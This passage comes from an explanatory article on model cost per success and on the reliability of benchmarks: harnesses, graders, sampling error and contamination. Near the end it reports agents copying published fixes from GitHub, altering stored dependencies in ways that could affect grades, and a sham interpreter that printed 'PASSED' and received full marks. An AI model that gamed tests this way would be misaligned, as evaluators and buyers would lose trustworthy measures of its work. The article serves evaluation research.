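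For the firm with 10,000 contracts, checking could cost far more than the model. Offer A costs about 21 cents per contract and Offer C about 2.5 cents. This example assumes that A gets 95% of contracts right and C 80%. If checking were free, each correct contract would cost 22 cents with A and 3 cents with C. The two costs are equal when a check costs 96 cents, or about one minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If the reviewer needs five minutes per contract, the whole job costs about $54,800 with A and $62,800 with C. Model charges make up 4% of the total for A and less than 1% for C.

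The experiment by Moreira and Lumburovska shows how much the ranking can change when failures count. Each model made 168 scored runs, so total spending divided by the number of perfect results gives a rough cost per success, without checking:

| Model | Cost per run | Perfect results in 168 runs | Spending per perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.12 | 14 | $1.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.61 | 26 | $3.94 |
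| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.89 | 8 | $39.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.41 | 13 | $56.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | $0.83 | 1 | $139.44 |

Qwen costs less per run than Sonnet or Opus but more per perfect result, though the latter figure rests on a single success and is very uncertain. Cost per success also depends on what counts as success. Sol earned at least half marks in 84 runs, and by that standard its cost per success is $1.22. Even this rough calculation is impossible for OWE-Bench and MKA. OWE-Bench has no pass mark, and Singh and colleagues chose not to report how often a model met every criterion, because with about 70 criteria per task, one small slip or grading error would turn a good result into a failure.

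### Repeated failures, unnoticed errors and unsolvable tasks

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is wrong if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. If each attempt costs $0.50, checking is free and the limit is three attempts, a buyer with one task of each kind spends $0.50 on the task the model can solve and $1.50 on the one it can't, or $2.00 for one correct result. With a success rate of 50%, the formula gives $1.00.

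Less extreme differences between tasks cause the same error. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, the buyer needs an average of 1.1 attempts for the first and 10 for the second, or 5.6 across the two. Calculating from the average success rate of 50% gives only two. A single benchmark score will usually make retrying look cheaper than it is, so a careful buyer would calculate the cost separately for each type of task. OWE-Bench results suggest that the problem is common, since scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task.

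Retrying may also be a poor use of the money. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever short run did better on the test cases the agent could see. Across five tasks, the long run scored 5.7 points higher on average, and the short runs did not win on any task. The long run would have won even if the better short run had always been chosen with hindsight.

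A second assumption is that every check is correct. Suppose that the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *f*, and that each accepted error later costs the buyer *L*. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the cost per correct result becomes:

(c + v + (1 − s) × f × L) ÷ s

A realistic value for *f* is 7.1%, the share of items failed by human experts that the automatic grader in MKA passed, even though its instructions spelled out the expected values. At that rate, if each check costs $2 and each missed error costs $100, the $0.50 model costs $12.10 per correct result and the $0.90 model $4.01, compared with $5.00 and $3.22 without the missed errors.

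Buyers cannot avoid this by asking the model to check its own work. In OWE-Bench, all 14 models overestimated how well their work would do on hidden test cases, by 21 points on average. One in seven software attempts passed every check available to the agent and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Agents given an extra hour and told to validate each change left their work unchanged more often but scored no better.

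If a model never solves a task, *s* is zero and the formula has no finite answer. On 6 of the 26 engineering tasks, Inkling failed to improve on the starting solution in any of its eight attempts. A buyer in this position needs a rule for stopping. If a person can do the job for *H*, another attempt saves *H* with probability *s*, so it is worth making only when:

c + v < s × H

Suppose a model's attempt and the check on it cost $2.50 together, and a lawyer would charge $50 for the same task. Another attempt is worth its cost only if its chance of success is above 5%. The buyer does not know that chance in advance, but each failure is a reason to lower the estimate.

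### Artificial Analysis's cost per task

The most visible published figures for cost per task come from Artificial Analysis, which added them to its Intelligence Index in June 2026. In the first figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, GPT-5.5 $0.99 and Claude Opus 4.8 $1.78. Artificial Analysis said it divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks in it.

Its later definition is a weighted average. For each benchmark, Artificial Analysis divides the cost of the run by the number of tasks, multiplies the result by the benchmark's weight in the index, and adds up the products:

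cost per task = Σ weight × (cost of running the benchmark ÷ number of tasks in it)

The cost covers tokens for input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. The price is either the developer's own or, according to Artificial Analysis, the median across all providers.

The two definitions can give very different results. The November 2026 version of the index contains 5,156 questions and tasks, of which 4,000 are exam-style questions that together carry 25% of the weight. If each of those questions costs 2 cents and every other task costs $10, the simple average is $2.26 and the weighted average is $7.51. On 30 July, Artificial Analysis announced a change of method that raised its estimates only slightly, so it had probably been weighting the benchmarks from the start.

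The cost per task also depends on which tasks are tested. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at "max" cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 at "max" cost $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis. In October, after the firm had added long scientific and programming tasks and dropped several older tests, the same models cost $6.24 and $13.04. Harder tasks probably explain most of the increase, though changes in token prices or cache use may have contributed. Comparing the two months therefore doesn't show whether the models became cheaper or more expensive to use.

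A model's reported cost per task can change even when the version of the index stays the same. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June and $2.75 in July, while Opus 4.8 went from $1.78 to $1.80. One reason such changes can happen is that, under its current method, Artificial Analysis combines the token counts with live measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache, instead of using the share of cached input recorded during the test. This should bring the estimate closer to what customers pay, but it also means that the estimate can change without a new test.

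The results differ again in the firm's own coding tests, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cost more than $4 per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis's co-founder.

A buyer also cannot get a cost per success from the index by dividing the cost by the score. The score combines success rates with other measures, including ratings from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work, so 58 points does not mean that a model completed 58% of the tasks.

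For the firm with the contracts, the closest match in the index is a test of reasoning over long professional documents, which counts for 5% of the score. Programming and science count for half. An average index task cost $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra, about 30 times the 21 cents that the firm expects to pay per contract with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

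## What a benchmark score measures

The cost per success depends on how often a model succeeds, and a buyer who has not yet run the model usually has only benchmark scores to estimate that from. Each score measures a particular combination of model, effort level, harness and grader (the person, program or second model that decides whether an answer is right). Changing any one of these can change the score.

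Even a single tester makes these choices differently from test to test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an agent may take up to 500 turns on a task in a business project but only 50 on a task in office software. In the office-software test, a task scores zero if the agent damages anything it should have left alone, however much of the work it finished. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the business projects, because a judge may favour models from its own family.

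### Same model, different harness

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts, and tested some models in more than one harness. Harnesses built for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on programming, though the general-purpose one was usually cheaper. On web-browsing tasks, Anthropic's models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's in SeeAct, so a tester who used only one would have unintentionally favoured one developer.

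Later studies compared harnesses that programmers use in daily work and found smaller effects on scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks. A given model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of the gaps could easily have been chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The difference in cost was probably smaller, since much of an agent's input is cached history and the harnesses did not all report tokens the same way.

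In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked whether changing the harness affects results more than running the same harness twice. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%.

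No harness was best overall, but some models scored notably higher or lower in a particular harness. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently in part because OpenCode did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other harnesses. The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar result for scores. On 58 chains of programming requests, none of three alternative harnesses raised the pass rate of any of four models.

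The harness matters more when it makes up for something the model lacks. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time and eight minutes per task. A harness that shortened old material and stepped in when the agent stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. A badly connected harness can also hide a model's ability. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

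Published scores for the same model can disagree. Vats and Golev report that the creators of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The developer of Qwen 3.6 Plus gave Opus 4.5 a higher score than either, 59.3%, and its own model 61.6%. Qwen's lead is 2.3 points on its developer's figures, but 3.8 or 9.5 points if the buyer uses the benchmark creators' scores for Opus 4.5.

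A buyer also has to know whether a ranking compares models alone or models in particular harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and estimated how well its rankings would hold up, on a scale from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (perfectly repeatable). Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99 if new tasks replaced the old ones. Rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, because some models gain more than others from a particular harness.

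Adding tasks barely helps with this problem, because every new task would go through the same few harnesses. Even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough, since most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, but they suggest that a company buying a finished coding agent can trust a leaderboard more than a company that, like the firm with the contracts, will put the model into its own software.

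### Effort levels and graders

More reasoning does not reliably raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort levels for four models in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher level did not improve the score in 21 of them. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones can gain a great deal from more reasoning, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the Intelligence Index.

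The effect of effort may also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, its pass rate on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in one harness and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two. This is weak evidence, since 11 points is only five tasks.

Graders make mistakes too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a widely used benchmark of 731 programming tasks, in which hidden tests decide whether the agent's code works. The old grading program failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because it could not install its tests over a file that the agent had also edited. In one case, the repaired program passed the same code.

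Another task asked the agent to list the applications on a computer. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", and every model failed. Once the instructions mentioned the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison passed. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours.

A low score can also result from formatting errors rather than a lack of ability. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) asked models to modernise the spelling of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century English. Most scored above 97%, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 32% because it wrote labels such as "no_change" where the answer had to be a word. A buyer could probably fix that fault with a clearer instruction, but could not identify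 it from the score alone.

### Sampling error

Suppose that a tester fixes the model, effort level, harness and grader. The score still depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 5.6 points. Given an unlimited supply of similar questions, the model might therefore get anywhere from about 74% to 86% right. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

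The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score, because both scores contain sampling error. If each model answered its own set of 198 questions and scored about 80%, the gap would have a standard error of 4.0 points (2.8 × √2) and a 95% interval of 7.9 points either way, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better.

Testers can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Here is an invented result for two models, P and Q:

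| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 150 |
| Only P right | 14 |
| Only Q right | 4 |
| Both wrong | 30 |

P scores 82.8% and Q 77.8%, a gap of 5.1 points before rounding. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the interval around the gap is 7.8 points either way, so P's lead could be chance. But 180 of the questions were equally easy or equally hard for both models and reveal nothing about which is better. Only the other 18 count, and they split 14 to 4. If *b* is the number of questions that only P got right and *c* the number that only Q got right, the standard error of the gap is:

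√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives 2.1 points and an interval from 0.9 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 only about 3% of the time. The calculation requires the result for each question, so a buyer with only the two headline scores cannot do it.

Even with pairing, a very small benchmark can miss large gaps. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs disagreed on only about six, and a true gap of 13 points would go undetected half the time. With 445 tasks, a gap of about 5 points would show up four times in five. Some advertised gains are smaller than that. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, for example, promotes its own harness with a 2.4-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Code, using the same model in both.

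Repeating the test is a simple safeguard against mistaking random variation for a real difference. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which scores varied by 2 to 6 points across ten runs of the same set-up. In their own tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one scored 3.4 points below another, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap between those two was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

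### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark of "legal reasoning" has low construct validity if a model can do well on it by remembering statutes.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search and screening by a language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

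Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These percentages are approximate because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also predates most of the agent benchmarks that sellers now quote. It gives the example of some benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle more awkward numbers.

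In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same subject ranked the models alike. Tests of "reasoning" agreed with tests of "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with each other. The two labels may therefore refer to much the same ability, at least as these benchmarks measure it.

Some tests resembled tests of another subject more than tests of their own. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one item states that a woman and a man often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The text gives no answer, and the model should say so. A model that picks the man may be biased or may reason badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Scoring methods also mattered, and benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended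 to resemble one another whatever their subject.

The seller of Offer B advertises a score on legal questions. Given these results, the firm cannot assume that the score reflects any specifically legal ability.

### From a benchmark to a buyer's own work

Tichý and colleagues tested models on work from their own field, labelling words and constructions for language research. They compared 48 models on nine tasks, but ran the flagship models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on only one because of the price. That task was to identify the function of the word "like" in 115 snippets of informal speech, such as introducing a quotation or filling a pause. Fable narrowly beat Astra, and the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat both.

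The best models scored about 95% on this task. With 115 items, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the order of the three may be due to chance. Even so, the result gives a researcher with this task no reason to pay for a flagship model.

Cheap models did well on only some tasks. The small Qwen3.8-27B scored above 90% at classifying certain English clauses and came within 2.5 points of the best model at tagging the grammar of eighteenth-century letters. But it scored only 61% at deciding whether an Old English noun was singular or plural, a choice between two answers, while the best model scored about 98%. A buyer who knew only the first two results would have expected a much higher score on the third.

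Despite such cases, there is evidence that benchmarks mostly agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes most of the variation in scores to a single dimension of general capability.

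Hardy and colleagues found that a model's general results can also predict its results on new benchmarks. They estimated each model's general ability from nine benchmarks, adjusting for the harness and the tasks, and compared the resulting ranking with those on four benchmarks they had left out. About 89% of model pairs came out in the same order, compared with 73% for a simple average of the nine scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, but the difference was in the same direction in all of them.

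General scores are therefore more useful to a buyer for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing from it. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that about one pair of models in four swaps order between two benchmarks. Models close in overall ability swap more often, and a shortlist consists of such models. Epoch AI also cautions that correlations are higher when a comparison covers a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, whereas buyers mostly choose between models on sale at the same time.

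A buyer also can't tell from a correlation how well any model will do. Two models could rank in the same order on every benchmark and succeed on 95% and 80% of one buyer's tasks, but on 40% and 10% of another's, and the cost per success would be very different for the two buyers. A buyer who shortlists models by general score may also miss a specialised model, which Epoch AI notes can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

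The firm with the contracts can learn more from its own small test. Running 200 contracts through all three offers would cost about $57 at the token counts in the worked bill, and having a reviewer spend five minutes checking each of the 600 results would cost $3,000. If Offer A gets 95% of the contracts right and Offer C gets 80%, as in the earlier example, the interval around the 15-point gap would be about 6 points either way, even without pairing the results by contract. The test could therefore separate those two offers, but not two that differed by only a few points.

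### When the best models all score near the maximum

A benchmark is saturated when the top models crowd so close to the maximum that it can hardly tell them apart. The repaired programming benchmark of Dan and colleagues has reached this point for the strongest models, so they also report results on a subset of 51 hard tasks:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
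| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by two tasks on the full benchmark, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. A buyer whose work resembles these tasks can therefore use either model and choose on price.

Saturation can also hide a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full benchmark but 29 points lower on the hard tasks. Gemini made up the difference on the other 591 tasks, where it solved about 98% and Sonnet about 94%. A company might therefore prefer Gemini if its work is mostly routine but Sonnet if it has many difficult cases. The comparison is not quite even, since Dan and colleagues picked the hard tasks partly because models had failed them, and the two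 models ran in different harnesses.

Near the maximum score, errors in the answer key can outweigh the differences between models. In Tichý and colleagues' clause-labelling task, the best run disagreed with the key on 6 of 318 items. The researchers checked the key and found 2 mistakes and 15 items open to interpretation.

Testers respond to saturation by writing harder tasks, but this becomes more expensive as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months over the preceding six years. If only tasks that take a skilled person more than a day challenge the best models, a benchmark of several hundred such tasks is very expensive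 to calibrate.

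## Contaminated and gamed benchmarks

Hard benchmarks take so much work to write that testers reuse them for years, and many are public. Training data is contaminated when it contains test questions, answers or close copies, and a model trained on it can score higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect text from all over the internet and their filters miss some test material. Developers can also raise a score without contamination, by training a model on similar exercises or by publishing only its best results.

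### How test material reaches a model

The contract question invented earlier asks for a liability limit of twice the annual fee, where the fee is $15,000 a month. A model could have an unfair advantage on it for any of these reasons:

- A website has copied the benchmark, and the training data includes that page.
- The training data includes a reworded version, such as "The supplier owes at most double its yearly charge, which it bills at $15,000 a month."
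- The answer, $360,000, appears in the training data or in the files that the tester gives the model.
- The model can search the web during the test and finds a page with the answer.

Test material can also enter training data indirectly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that developers may train on datasets that others derived from a benchmark, which may contain none of the benchmark's exact wording.

Programming benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination, because many of them use real faults from public software projects that have already published the fixes. Some tasks also contain the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench, which found the solution in the description or comments of about a third of the tasks.

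Looked-up answers have become a problem as models have gained web access. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-searching agent on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 98% of questions right when it had found both a benchmark page and the answer, compared with 84% when it had found only the page. The researchers estimate that such finds raised overall scores by at most 4%. The effect is limited partly because finding an answer doesn't help when the agent would have worked it out anyway.

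### Practising the task without seeing the questions

A developer can train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, much as a student prepares for an exam by doing similar exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating but show that it can distort comparisons between models.

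Researchers tested 56 open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, newer ones, from after November 2023, beat older ones by 19 points on GSM8K and 7 points on MMLU. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, using about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which could easily be chance.

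Memorized answers probably do not explain the original lead. On two other benchmarks, the newer models were no better when the researchers measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models took a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the same questions as multiple choice. A model that had memorized the answers should have done well in both formats.

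Practice can make a model more useful if it carries over to a buyer's work, but a firm that reviews contracts gains little from a model's skill at multiple-choice questions. Most buyers also can't apply the correction, because it requires training every model in the comparison. The models in the study had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

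### Methods of detection and what they miss

**Text overlap.** A developer can search its training data for passages that also occur in a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then similar meaning. The later steps can catch paraphrases that a search for identical words would miss. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it would miss a training text that contained only an answer. Overlap searches can also raise false alarms when a benchmark quotes a common source such as Wikipedia. Outsiders can rarely run these searches because most developers keep their training data secret.

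*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for contamination that does not need the training data. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that was trained on the file several times may have learned that order.

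The tester joins the questions into one long text and asks the model how probable that text is. The tester then shuffles the questions and asks again, say 99 times. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions are more probable than the original, the probability of so good a result by chance is:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

If none of the 99 shuffled versions beats the published order, *p* is 0.01, which is strong evidence that the model saw the file. Much smaller values would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks, shuffle the questions within each block, and calculate for each one:

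s = log probability in published order − average log probability when shuffled

For a model that has not seen the file, *s* averages zero across the blocks. A clearly positive average points to contamination.

To check the method, the researchers planted ten benchmarks in a small model's training text. The test detected all seven that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. Tests of four existing open-weight models on eight benchmarks found little evidence of contamination, but these results rule out only repeated, word-for-word copies with the questions in their original order. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which most sellers of closed models do not provide.

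A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If a model does much better on tasks published before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorized some of the older tasks. *Harness or Model?* (2026) cites long-term studies that found such drops. But as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, the newer tasks are different and may be harder. A tester can partly check this with a model that has a later cutoff, whose training data could include both sets. If its score drops just as much, difficulty is the more likely cause. The method also depends on knowing the cutoff and the exact version of the model, but providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name.

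Testers can check for contamination by asking a model for details of a task that it could not have worked out. They need a control, because models are good at guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an experiment in which models named the right file to edit up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but also up to 53% for tasks from elsewhere.

Testers can also look for memorization by comparing a model's solution with the published one. In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), an agent added the same safety check in the same place as the human programmer, but with a different error message and an extra comment. A word-by-word comparison would have made the two fixes look unrelated. A close match does not prove memorization either, because a simple fault may have only one sensible fix. *DDBench* (2026) reports that 53 of 204 successful fixes closely resembled the official ones. The researchers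 read the records of how the agent reached those 53 fixes and found no strong evidence of memorization, though they could not rule it out.

### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, whose questions had been public since 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. After checking the answers and matching the difficulty to GSM8K's, the researchers kept 1,205 problems and named the set GSM1k.

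A twin test is informative only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked which was the odd one out. People were right 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both sets.

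Several models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points. For models that score about 80%, the 95% interval around the gap between two sets of this size is about 3 points either way, so an 8-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. Scores fell at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

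The leading developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic that memorizing the old problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral probably didn't clean the training data for that model alone.

Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to drop more. But one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. The researchers suspect that its training had passed on information about the correct solution steps. The Llemma models barely dropped, even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also cause a drop by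 training on similar problems, or by using GSM8K scores to decide which version of a model to release.

A model whose score dropped could still do more than repeat old answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. A buyer in 2024 would have been wrong to dismiss it, but would have had reason to expect somewhat worse results than its GSM8K score indicated.

### The case against SWE-bench Verified

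SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most cited measures of programming ability. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, all of which experienced programmers had reviewed. In each task, the model must fix a bug in one of 12 public Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty grading. Programmers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task had not asked for.

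The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A solution could pass one of them only with a setting named "edit_only", which the task did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the project added such a setting.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given little more than a task's number, Gemini reproduced the new line of code and where it belonged.

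These results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected tasks for each model, so a buyer cannot correct the scores. GPT-5 had access to the fixes and could have given hints, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmark and might benefit from discrediting it, but it also reported contamination in its own model. Epoch AI independently labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

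The two problems make each other worse because the faulty tasks reward memory in particular. When a hidden test requires a name that the task does not mention, a capable model that has never seen the fix will usually fail, while a model that remembers it can pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

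Developers also differ in how they handle tasks a model may have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checked three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization before publishing results for Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect tasks out of its main scores. If another developer reports a score on all the tasks, the two scores are based on different sets of tasks.

### Agents that find the answer during the test

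An agent that can run commands and search the web can look up a fix it does not remember. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved only 237 of them when it was blocked from GitHub, the site where the projects store their code. In a parallel repair project that they describe, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

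With the internet blocked, agents could no longer download a fix, but some altered stored copies of other software that the task depended on, which could affect the grade without appearing in the submitted code. Dan and colleagues also showed how weak the original grading was by writing a program that fixed nothing, replaced the Python interpreter with a script that printed "PASSED", and received full marks. Their new version prevents such tricks by grading each solution on a clean copy of the system, but a model can still use a fix it remembers from training.

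The test machine may also contain the answer. For one multilingual version of SWE-bench, the test machines included each software project's history of changes made after the fault, including the official fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports results for eight models on 300 of these tasks before and after its researchers removed that history. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. The 2-point drop is only six tasks and could be random variation, but that is less likely for the 8-point drop, which is 24 tasks.

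*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that four Qwen models all scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro when their instructions explicitly covered git, the program that stores a project's history. If the fix is available in that history, part of the score depends on whether the agent looks for it.

Tests of web search have a different problem, because an agent may be able to answer from its training data without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions meant to require a long search. With no search tools and four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them, compared with 73.0% with search. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4% without search and 69.8% with it. The two models' scores with search are close, but DeepSeek relied on search for far more of its answers. A model's training data can contain the facts behind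 a question without containing the question itself, so these results don't necessarily show contamination.

The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking on BrowseComp did not reliably predict their ranking on the new questions. People needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the drop.

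### Choosing which results to publish

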